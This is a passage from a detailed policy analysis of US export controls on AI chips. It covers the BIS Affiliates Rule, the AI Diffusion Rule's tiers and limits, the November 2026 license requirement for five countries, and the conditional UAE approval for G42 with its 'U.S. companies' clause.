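| 49% of a holding company that an independent family runs | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The control tests give the better answer for Straits Compute. But nobody can look up control in a share register, and a broad definition can cover too many companies. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), an English appeal judge remarked that on a literal reading of the control test, Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia. Later judgments have read the test more narrowly. A control test for chips would raise the same question about the Chinese Communist Party, and BIS would need to answer it before a distributor in Taipei could apply the test to an order.

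Treasury has lately moved a little toward the European position. On March 31, 2026 it published an advisory on sham transactions, in which sanctioned owners pretend to give up their shares. OFAC (2026) presents the advisory as a supplement to the 50 percent rule, with factors for judging whether a sale of shares really happened. An owner that truly sells down to 49 percent is still below the threshold. Davis Polk argues that the advisory "erodes" the clear line between ownership and control, and Lebedeva (2026), in *Sham Transactions & Sanctions Evasion*, believes it brings the US approach into line with those of the UK and EU, but that seems too strong.

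### How many companies the rule would add

The estimates of how many subsidiaries the rule covers come from firms that sell ownership screening, which the rule more or less requires, so these firms benefit from high estimates. Before BIS issued the rule, Kharon expected it to cover "thousands" of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with the 3,396 parties then on the Entity List. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) puts the figure at "tens of thousands" but doesn't explain the count.

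Using its map of Chinese corporate ownership as of October 18, 2025, WireScreen (2025) found over 20,000 companies in which listed parties or their affiliates held 50 percent or more, alone or together. The list had about 1,300 China-related parties, so the rule would increase the number covered more than fifteenfold. But the 20,000 include companies that have closed or lost their registration, and WireScreen doesn't give a figure without them. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary at or above the 50 percent threshold.

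BIS forecast only 245 extra license applications a year across all types of goods, or roughly one for every 80 companies in WireScreen's count. Many of the subsidiaries presumably buy nothing subject to the EAR, and many exporters would drop such a customer rather than apply for a license.

### What the rule adds for AI chips

The rule would be a large change for most goods. Reuters reported that it might affect factories making older chips as well as the aircraft and medical equipment sectors, where a subsidiary of a listed company can often buy without a license. The change would be smaller for AI chips, because the headquarters and parent test applies whether or not BIS has listed the parent.

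Sayari's two case studies show how much the tests overlap. Harxon, a satellite communications company in Shenzhen whose majority owner is on the Entity List, already needs a license for AI chips because it is in China. Latamfiberhome is an Ecuadorian cable company whose website gives no sign of foreign owners. Fiberhome, a listed Chinese company, owns 51 percent of it and an Ecuadorian company owns the rest. The case illustrates hidden ownership well, but Latamfiberhome would need a license for H100s under the 2023 test because its majority owner is Chinese. The Affiliates Rule would change its position for ordinary network equipment.

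The Affiliates Rule would matter for AI chips in a few kinds of cases. One is a company with no clear parent, such as a Frankfurt venture split evenly between a Shanghai manufacturer and a German one. If BIS had listed the Shanghai partner, the venture would need a license, whoever its parent is. So would a Munich company owned 30 and 20 percent by two listed Chinese firms and 50 percent by its German founder, even though it has no Chinese parent in the usual sense.

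The 50 percent rule also covers subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the restricted countries. Suppose BIS lists a Malaysian distributor for smuggling, and the distributor owns a subsidiary in Japan. The headquarters and parent test would not cover the subsidiary, because nobody in the ownership chain is Chinese, and Japan has no destination requirement. This may be the rule's most useful application to chip diversion, since such middlemen are typically local. The rule would not apply if the distributor's owner held the Japanese company personally instead of through the distributor.

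The rule could also change the outcome for buyers that already need a license. BIS now reviews license applications for certain chips for China case by case, and an unlisted Shanghai subsidiary of a listed company can apparently apply under that policy. Under the Affiliates Rule, the subsidiary would instead be subject to its owner's review policy, which is often a presumption of denial.

Since November 19, 2026, the 50 percent rule has determined whether a license is necessary in fewer countries. The new destination requirements that Holland & Knight list for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates cover most buyers there regardless of their shareholders. The rule would now matter mainly in Europe, Japan and other places with no general license requirement for AI chips.

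### In force for six weeks

The Affiliates Rule was in effect from September 29 through November 9, 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs. BIS suspended it from November 10 as part of a trade truce with China. Under the Federal Register notice (2025) of the suspension, the rule would return automatically a year later. On November 9, 2026, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has not revised the rule and has not yet considered the public comments on it.

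For now, the "legally distinct" standard applies again (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Lawyers disagree about whether the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that it does. That is hard to reconcile with the first suspension notice, in which BIS suspended "all changes" the rule made, including those to the part of the EAR that contains the red flag. Either way, the older prohibition on supplying a front company remains in force, so an exporter that ignores a listed shareholder is still taking a risk.

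The six weeks are weak evidence of how the rule would affect chip sales, because BIS had issued a temporary license, valid until December 1, 2025, that covered many of the affected buyers. It allowed exports to affiliates of parties on the Entity List or Military End-User List if the affiliates were in allied or partner countries, and to those parties' joint ventures with American or allied companies almost anywhere. A sale to the Frankfurt venture would have qualified under both provisions.

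## Favoring buyers that are American or from allied countries

BIS also tries to limit diversion by making purchases easier for buyers it trusts, and it has judged trust largely by where the buyer or its parent is headquartered. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have favored companies from the United States and 18 other countries. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, and it has exempted only American companies there.

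### Why a headquarters might stand for trust

The US government can punish a company whose head office or parent is in the United States. BIS can demand its records and fine it, and the Justice Department can prosecute executives who live within reach of an American court. A Malaysian data center company with no American assets or staff would be harder to punish.

BIS's *News and Updates* reported in February 2026 that Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, had agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The machines were worth about $126 million, and the penalty was twice that, the most the law allows. The company also agreed to several audits of its export compliance and to annual certifications. Applied Materials was a seller, but an American data center owner that let its chips go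 to China could face penalties under the same regulations.

BIS can also take away a buyer's favored status without going to court. In August 2025 it ended a program that had let a few foreign chipmakers send American equipment to their factories in China without licenses, and gave them 120 days to obtain licenses. BIS's reason was that the program put American companies at a disadvantage, not that anyone had misused it. The threat of losing favored status may therefore encourage buyers to follow the rules, but they can lose it even if they do.

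### How the AI Diffusion Rule ranked countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the agency never enforced, required a license to send the most strictly controlled AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement depending on the buyer's location, headquarters and parent company.

Lawyers sorted the countries into tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 1 was the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose these countries because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Tier 1 did not include Poland or Greece, both NATO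 members. Existing rules still applied to the restricted countries, and every other country was in Tier 2.

A buyer in Tier 1 could get chips without a license if its headquarters and any ultimate parent were also in Tier 1. A Munich subsidiary of an Indian group would have failed this condition even though Germany was in Tier 1. The buyer also had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP or more in total, about 16,000 H100s.

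A separate exception allowed any buyer with no headquarters or parent in a restricted country to receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of orders were below this limit, especially those from universities and medical institutions. But the limit applied to each buyer, so ten locally owned shell companies might together have collected 17,000 H100s a year. BIS guarded against this by barring sales through distributors and requiring sellers to report any shipment over 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

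Larger orders for Tier 2 countries needed a license or "validated end user" status, which let a data center company receive chips without a license for each order. BIS offered two versions of this status. Universal status was for companies from Tier 1 countries and covered data centers almost anywhere outside the restricted countries. National status was also open to companies from Tier 2 countries but covered one country at a time.

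| Buyer | Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company using the small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All companies buying under licenses that count against a Tier 2 country's allocation | 790 million TPP in total through 2027 | 49,900 |
| A company with national status, per country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
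| A company with universal status | 7% of its own computing power in any one Tier 2 country, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company's size |
| An American company with universal status | The same, and no more than 50% outside the United States | Depends on the company's size |

BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave security assurances. Once buyers had used up the allocation, BIS would deny further applications that counted against it. Chips for validated companies did not count against the allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so a country could host far more computing power than its allocation if validated companies owned the chips.

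The percentages for universal status applied to all the AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. An American group with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries combined, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. A small cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have used universal status to put only 1,400 in Malaysia, fewer than an unvetted buyer could buy there each year under the small-order exception.

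BIS set the 50 percent limit to keep the clusters that train the most advanced models in places with a low risk of diversion, but it also accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. Because the limit applied to each company's total, developers could expand overseas as long as they also expanded at home. The limit shows that in 2025 BIS did not consider an American owner a sufficient safeguard for a data center in a riskier country, though it did not reflect distrust of American companies.

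### Ownership and site conditions for validated companies

A validated company had to meet conditions on its owners as well as its headquarters. It had to report stakes held by companies from restricted countries, or by anyone on the Entity List or the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned parties. It also had to report loans and similar financing. BIS exempted holdings in companies traded mainly on a Tier 1 stock exchange if they were below 1 percent or $1 million, "whichever is lower."

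Because the threshold was 1 percent or $1 million, "whichever is lower," the $1 million figure would have applied to any company worth more than $100 million. Smaller companies rarely build large data centers. A Chinese fund with $2 million of shares in a $1 trillion company would have been reportable, although 1 percent of that company is $10 billion. On a literal reading, the biggest American cloud companies would have had to trace tiny holdings among millions of shareholders.

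BIS also ruled out foreign ownership, control or influence linked to a restricted country, without setting a percentage threshold. It borrowed the standards from the rules for contractors that handle classified information, and added questions about the company's finances and counterintelligence concerns over its managers and owners. This comes closer to a true control test than the headquarters and parent test. BIS could apply it because it would have examined each applicant individually, using documents the applicant supplied.

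The remaining conditions concerned the site. A validated data center needed an annual outside cybersecurity assessment, and its server rooms could not have windows. It needed guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to vet staff who could enter unescorted, and it had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility twice a year.

### The November 2026 license requirement for five countries

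In November 2026, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, allocations and validated status for data centers. It replaced them with the much shorter test for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The license requirement also covers transfers within any of these countries.

BIS decides applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it weighs the effect on national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The last two factors concern the country, so BIS may refuse a well-run Malaysian company because of its government's record. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

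The exemption for American buyers applies if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The Tier 1 exception of 2025 instead required both the buyer and any parent to be in the favored group. If a Malaysian businessman set up a company with a real head office in Houston and ordered servers for Johor, in southern Malaysia, the company would apparently qualify, because its owner is a person and not a parent company. This is one reason smugglers might use American fronts. A Chinese group's Houston subsidiary would still need a license under the 2023 headquarters and parent test.

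The phrase "ultimate consignee or end user" is also ambiguous. If an American company receives the servers and leases all of them to a Malaysian company to run, the consignee is American but the end user isn't. The wording, as lawyers report it, seems to exempt the sale, but an exporter would be wise to ask BIS first.

A factory in Penang that installs AI chips in servers may not need the American exemption, because BIS kept an exception for manufacturing. The 2025 version covers private companies that develop, produce or store AI chips and have no headquarters or parent in a restricted country. They may not use the chips to train models. BIS also excluded companies that a government other than the United States wholly owns or controls, so a state-owned Malaysian manufacturer would not qualify.

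### What the monthly reports contain

The American exemption depends on reports to BIS. The exporter, reexporter or transferor files them, not the American buyer, according to Morrison Foerster. National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the chip's export classification, down to the paragraph
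- the product name and stock number
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so a seller that delivered servers on November 30, 2026 had one day to file. The reports will give BIS a running total of American-held AI chips in each of the five countries, which it did not have when most of these shipments needed no license.

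The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not easily match a server found in Shenzhen to a reported sale. It also omits minority shareholders, the security of the site and the customers who will rent the chips. BIS can learn from a report that 2,000 chips went to an American company in Johor, but it would have to inspect the building to know whether they are still there.

### Three orders for the same building

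Suppose three cloud companies each want servers with 2,000 H100s, or 31.7 million TPP, for the same building in Johor. One is headquartered in Seattle, one in Tokyo, and one in Kuala Lumpur with only Malaysian shareholders. None has a Chinese owner or plans to serve Chinese customers.

| Buyer's headquarters | Under the AI Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | Just before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
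|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | License with a presumption of approval, or universal status if it owned the equivalent of 28,600 H100s | No license | No license, but the seller files a monthly report |
| Tokyo | Same as Seattle | No license | License, reviewed case by case |
| Kuala Lumpur | License until Malaysia's allocation ran out, or national status | No license | License, reviewed case by case |

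The 28,600 figure comes from the 7 percent limit, since 2,000 is 7 percent of about 28,600. The Kuala Lumpur company's order would have used 4 percent of Malaysia's allocation.

The Tokyo company's position changed most between the two rules. BIS would have treated it like the Seattle company in 2025, but now treats it like the Kuala Lumpur one. It can still put the same servers in Osaka without a license, because Japan has no destination requirement, but it would need a license to move them to Johor later.

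The Seattle company also faces restrictions. Selling its servers to the Kuala Lumpur company would require a license for the transfer within Malaysia. Renting all 2,000 chips to a Shanghai developer would exceed the 12 million TPP limit in the remote access rule, which applies to American companies too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that rule as applying to data centers anywhere.

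The Kuala Lumpur company can avoid its own application by renting computing power from the Seattle company instead of owning the chips. BIS may welcome this because the hardware stays with an owner it can fine, but the arrangement also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over their Malaysian rivals.

### Ownership caps in Congress

The American exemption contains no limit on foreign shareholders. A Seattle company could be 40 percent owned by a Chinese investor and still qualify, as long as the investor did not count as its ultimate parent. A cap on ownership from "countries of concern," which include China, would address this directly.

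Two bills define a trusted buyer that way. The GAIN AI Act would also give American customers priority over buyers in countries of concern when chips are scarce. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over sales of powerful chips to China and other adversaries, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. Neither appears to have become law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors often change percentages between drafts, so caps in earlier versions may be out of date.

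How regulators count ownership can matter as much as the percentage they allow. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap on Chinese ownership is 10 percent and that Chinese investors own half of a fund that owns 15 percent of an American data center company. The company would pass if regulators multiplied the stakes to get 7.5 percent, but not if they counted the whole fund as Chinese, as the Affiliates Rule does with a fund half owned by listed parties.

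A cap on shares would also, once again, miss investors who have more control than their stake suggests. A Chinese investor with 9 percent of the shares and a contract to run the data center would be under the 10 percent cap but could still control the chips. The 2025 review of foreign control could have caught this investor, because BIS would have read the contract. A cap is much easier to apply, but someone still has to know who owns the buyer, and private American companies generally don't report their owners to the government.

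### Whether an American owner makes a site safer

The location of a buyer's headquarters is a fair proxy for security if it predicts how the buyer will behave, even though it does nothing to protect the chips. It probably does predict this for the largest American cloud companies, which run their own data centers, want to keep buying chips for decades and could lose far more than they would earn from smuggling a few racks. A distributor can also check a well-known company's head office in minutes, while inspecting a data center takes days and some expertise.

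But the exemption also covers a company that opened its American office last month and has no reputation or other business to lose. The argument about incentives depends on a buyer's size and history, and the rule, as lawyers describe it, has no condition on either.

American ownership has also not prevented violations by large companies. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to a $95 million BIS penalty in July 2025. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organizations that develop supercomputers for China's military. Local staff at a data center in Johor could also break the rules. Neither the Cadence case nor the one against Applied Materials involved AI chips, so they can't show how often American data center owners lose control of hardware. They may make American companies look worse than they are,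 because BIS can more easily investigate a company in California than one in Penang.

The US government can penalize some foreign companies too. Bosch, a German engineering group, agreed in June 2026 to a BIS penalty of about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software from abroad, after reporting itself and cooperating. A large Japanese cloud company is more like Bosch than like a new Malaysian company, so if the exemption exists because BIS can punish the owner, the Japanese company should arguably be exempt too. BIS may instead have chosen a single-country exemption because it is simple, or because it wants American companies to own the data centers.

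Punishment also comes years after the violation. Applied Materials made illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. Guards and locked server rooms can stop a theft as it happens, whoever owns the company. Under the current exemption, an American company with a poorly guarded building in Johor doesn't need a license, but a Japanese company with a well-guarded one does.

BIS could narrow this gap without reviving the whole 2025 system. The easiest old condition to restore would probably be the twice-yearly count of chips at each facility. If someone independent checked the count, an American owner would have to account for missing chips within about six months, while investigators still had some chance of finding them.

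## Requiring a foreign company to become American: the case of G42

Since July 10, 2026, G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centers and sells AI services, has been able to buy AI chips for use in the United Arab Emirates without a license. Its approval expires on April 6, 2027. BIS wrote that G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply for approval again, but it did not define the term. BIS favors companies that are already American in Malaysia and the four other countries covered by the November 2026 license requirement, but it seems to be asking a foreign company to become American in the UAE.

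### Who can buy without a license

In the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies, citing the country's support in the war with Iran. The move would normally have ended the destination-based license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only three classes of recipient.

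| Approved to receive AI chips | Also eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization is a license exception for other sensitive goods, such as some satellites and military equipment. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees. An Emirati ministry can therefore receive H100s without a license, but a company it owns can't.

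The ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the list. If Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary took delivery of servers for an unlisted Dubai bank to run, the seller would need a license. Approval also doesn't override the headquarters and parent test, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out. G42 would therefore still need a license to transfer its chips to a Chinese company's Dubai branch.

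Other companies can ask BIS to list them. The Secretary of Commerce considers the applicant's compliance record, consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and decides within 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that BIS has not explained what an application should contain. BIS did not list MGX, an Emirati AI investment firm, but promised favorable review of license applications involving it.

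This is stricter toward American companies than the exemption in the five countries. A Seattle cloud company outside the eight can have H100s delivered to Johor if the seller files a monthly report, but delivery to Abu Dhabi would require a license or a place on the list. Becoming American would therefore not be enough to give G42 license-free access, because BIS would also have to keep it on the list.

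### A condition outside the regulation

The phrase "U.S. companies" appears only in the preamble, where BIS explains the rule. Under a note in the regulation itself, the approval of G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027," unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note contains no exception for a company that has become American.

Under a literal reading of the note, G42 could move its head office to Texas in March and still lose its approval on April 6 if BIS did nothing. BIS could also extend the approval with a short notice even if G42 had changed nothing. G42 could cite the preamble to argue that BIS owed it an extension, but courts mostly use preambles to resolve ambiguity, and the note is clear. In practice, BIS will probably decide what satisfies the phrase when the date comes.

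Lawyers' summaries of the clause differ about what G42 must become and what happens if it doesn't. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) and Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) both note that BIS left "U.S. companies" undefined. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* substitutes "U.S.-headquartered companies." BIS may have meant something different, since it wrote "U.S.-headquartered AI entities" in the same paragraph of the preamble, though the substitution is a natural guess because most BIS chip rules rely on headquarters. BIS also didn't use "U.S. person," which the EAR define to include any company organized under American law.

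Egan, Leiter and colleagues' *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) and Covington say the approvals expire unless the companies become American. (Egan and colleagues give the date as April 10, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on July 14 instead of its effective date.) Greenberg Traurig, Morrison Foerster and Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) add that G42 can apply again. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* mentions the expiry but not the condition. The rule's preamble supports the softer reading, in which April 6 is a renewal date, though the first two accounts alone might suggest that G42 faced an ultimatum.

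To be sure of an answer by then, G42 would have to apply by March 2, 2027, because BIS allows itself 30 days to decide and five more to notify the applicant. It should apply earlier, because approval only starts the process of adding a company to the list.

Even if the approval lapsed, G42 could apply for ordinary licenses, as it did in 2025. It could presumably keep the chips it already had, because the license requirement applies to shipments and transfers. The eight American companies could continue importing chips for their own Emirati data centers. The lapse would mostly affect future purchases, which matter a great deal to G42 because it is planning years of construction.

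### Four ways to become American

A US company could mean one incorporated in an American state, one headquartered in the United States or one that Americans own. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, also raised the possibility in November 2026 of separating the sensitive parts of G42 under a US-controlled board. Who would direct the chips, and whom the US government could hold to account, would depend on which arrangement was used.

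| Change at G42 | Who would direct the chips | Whom US authorities could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation in a US state | The same people in Abu Dhabi | An American legal entity, possibly with few assets or staff in the country |
| US headquarters | Senior managers in the United States, chosen by the same owners | The company and its top managers |
| Sale of a majority stake to Americans | A board chosen by the new owners, if votes follow shares | The company's American owners, to the extent that they were involved or responsible |
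| Separate US-controlled unit | The unit's board, for the unit's chips only | The unit and its American directors |

Incorporating in the United States would be the cheapest way for G42 to become American. Its shareholders could set up a company in Delaware and exchange their shares for shares in it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, could still chair the company, and the same engineers would run the same servers. BIS could fine the Delaware company and demand its records, but would have trouble collecting the fine if all the company's money was in Abu Dhabi. BIS would also be inconsistent if it accepted incorporation as enough for G42 but not for Chinese buyers.

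Moving the headquarters to the United States would do more, because American prosecutors could reach the people who make the decisions. But those people would still answer to Emirati shareholders, who could replace them. The move would also apparently let G42 receive chips in Malaysia or Brazil without a license under the November 2026 rule. BIS may not have intended that when it wrote the UAE rule four months earlier.

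The effect of selling a majority stake depends on who buys it. Suppose that three American funds bought 17 percent each and the Emirati shareholders kept 49 percent. If every share carried one vote and the Emiratis voted together, they would need the support of only one fund to win a majority vote. The funds might also have Emirati investors whom they would not want to upset. A single American buyer with 51 percent would have control, unless the Emirati side kept special voting rights or a veto.

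BIS wouldn't need to define anything for one kind of sale. If Microsoft or another of the eight listed companies bought a majority of G42, G42 would be the buyer's subsidiary in the ordinary sense. The regulation approves those companies' subsidiaries with no expiry date, and it would also make G42 eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization.

A separate unit would resemble the Pentagon's arrangements with foreign-owned contractors, in which American directors run the sensitive business and the foreign owner collects the profits but can't give certain orders. Of the four changes, this could have the most effect on who controls the chips without making the Emiratis give up the rest of the company. But it fits the clause badly, because BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 themselves must become American. A new unit wouldn't be on the approved list until BIS added it. G42 would probably also be the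 unit's largest customer, so the American directors would have to monitor how their own shareholder used the chips.

None of these changes would move the servers or replace the local staff who have access to them, but a majority sale or a separate unit might put someone in charge who would be less likely to allow a violation.

### What G42 had already done about diversion

US officials worried mainly about G42's ties to China. Huawei had supplied the company with servers and other data center equipment. According to Fortune's *Emirati AI company picks side against China* (2023), chief executive Peng Xiao said G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware and was winding down relationships with Chinese partners that might pose security risks. In early 2024 he said the company had sold its investments in China.

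In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. The investment came with a binding assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that gave Microsoft rights to audit how G42 used the technology. The audit rights probably matter more for diversion than the shares do, because an auditor can examine customer records and report what they contain, while other directors can outvote Microsoft's.

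These steps didn't convince everyone. Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025) cited Bloomberg reporting that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would break with China entirely. After the July rule, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) criticized BIS for giving license-free access to a company with an alleged history of passing technology to China. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that to the best of his knowledge G42 had severed its Chinese ties.

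G42 has also built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of data center controls developed with guidance from both governments. G42 says the controls include restrictions on physical and remote access, staff screening, continuous logging, and the separation of regulated computing from other work. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." G42 said that the Regulated Technology Environment would govern those chips. By April 2026 the US State Department was calling it "already operational," according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

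In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent" to build a more ambitious monitoring system, a "common operating picture" that would verify the location of its American chips and use cryptography to track what they were doing. Helberg said that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using the clusters improperly, as Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026). But the State Department's April statement described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the idea, and no later announcement appears to confirm that the system is running. Most of what outsiders know about the controls already in place also comes from G42 and the two governments.

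The July rule changed the legal status of these safeguards. BIS can attach conditions to a license and penalize a company that breaches them, and it did attach conditions in November 2025. The text of the July listing of G42 and Core42 contains no security or reporting conditions, though private agreements between the governments may. The expiry date may therefore be BIS's most direct way to make sure G42 maintains the safeguards for chips it buys under the listing.

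### Talks about selling a stake

The Wall Street Journal first reported in July 2026, within days of the rule, that G42 was thinking of selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that G42 was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to protect its access to chips.

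Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the talks about a possible majority sale. They described two options, an American majority shareholder or a new vehicle established in the United States, and said that nobody had made a final decision. G42 declined to discuss confidential talks. TNW, which summarized the Bloomberg story, said it had not independently verified the talks.

The sale was still unconfirmed in early November, when EnterpriseAM reported that no potential American buyer had been named. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had "US shareholders, and US-based entities" and was still assessing options that suited its long-term goals. G42 may be arguing that it is already American enough. BIS did not respond to EnterpriseAM's questions, and its news releases through early December 2026 contain nothing further about the condition. With four months left, G42 has time to incorporate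 in Delaware or apply for renewal, but a majority sale of a company this size would be hard to complete unless the talks are much further along than reported.

G42 has strong reasons to want certainty. TNW reports that it is building a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, under a partnership that would allow imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The November 2025 license covered 7 percent of one year's maximum. TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing. But BIS can revise its list whenever it likes, as Squire Patton Boggs notes, so TNW goes too far when it says that ownership turns a license into "a property right." Foreign chipmakers lost their favored status in China in 2025 even though that status had no expiry date.

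### Why BIS might have written the clause

Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how seriously to take it. The publication gives three possible explanations, none of which BIS has endorsed.

The clause may be a security checkpoint that lets G42 have its chips now and gives the US government a date on which to look again and withdraw if there is evidence of diversion to China. The lack of written security conditions supports this explanation, since an expiry date is a crude substitute for them. But a checkpoint needs only a date, so this doesn't explain why G42 must become American. BIS could have checked G42's controls without that requirement by asking for an audit or a working common operating picture by April 2027.

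The temporary approval may instead be a bargaining tool, giving American negotiators something to trade when they discuss other matters, such as the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. BIS mentioned the country's investment commitments when it announced the rule, so the subjects were evidently linked. A vague condition can also help in bargaining, because one side can ask for a great deal and settle for less. The Emirati side has leverage too. Emirati investors hold stakes in leading American AI companies, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, which would both lose if G42 ran short of chips.

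The third explanation is that the Trump administration wants equity. It has taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government special rights over the company's decisions. Requiring G42, the largest AI company in the Gulf, to become American would fit that pattern only loosely, because a sale to private American investors would give the government no shares. The clause may also have been an improvised compromise between officials who wanted to approve G42 permanently and others who didn't want to approve it at all, but no public evidence settles this.

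Bargaining seems the most likely explanation, because it accounts for both the deadline and the missing definition. Security could also be a reason, since the same date can serve both purposes.

Political opponents have questioned the approval itself. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* links a series of decisions that favored the UAE to a deal four days before President Trump's inauguration, in which Emirati-linked investors bought almost half of World Liberty Financial, his family's cryptocurrency company. Helberg rejected the suggestion when Democrats raised it in February, and said the UAE had received nothing it couldn't otherwise have had. No investigation has found improper conduct. The dispute points to a weakness of approving companies by name. Anyone can check whether BIS applied a headquarters test evenly, but it is much harder to show that an official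 had good reasons for choosing one company over another.

### The objection from sovereign computing

G42 sells governments and large companies in the Middle East and Africa what the industry calls "sovereign AI," computing power that customers can use while keeping their data under their own legal and political control. American ownership could undermine this offer, because American authorities with a warrant can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the servers are abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of data centers whose selling point is that US law doesn't apply.

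That selling point is already weaker than it sounds, because American export rules apply to the chips wherever they are, Microsoft can audit part of the business, and the proposed common operating picture would show US officials how G42 uses its clusters. But a customer such as a health ministry might accept US officials knowing that it runs a model on 500 chips and still refuse to give them a way to obtain its patient records.

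The extent of the problem depends on which change G42 makes. Incorporating the whole company in Delaware would be a particularly bad choice, because it would put all of G42's customer data within easier reach of American courts while leaving control of the chips in Abu Dhabi. A majority sale would expose the data in a similar way, since a court could order the American parent to produce whatever it could obtain from its subsidiary, but the US government would get a real change of control.

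With a separate unit, only that unit's customers would be exposed to American jurisdiction. G42 could then keep its Emirati business for governments that wanted to stay outside that jurisdiction, but the Emirati business would need licenses for its chips after April 6 unless BIS renewed its approval.

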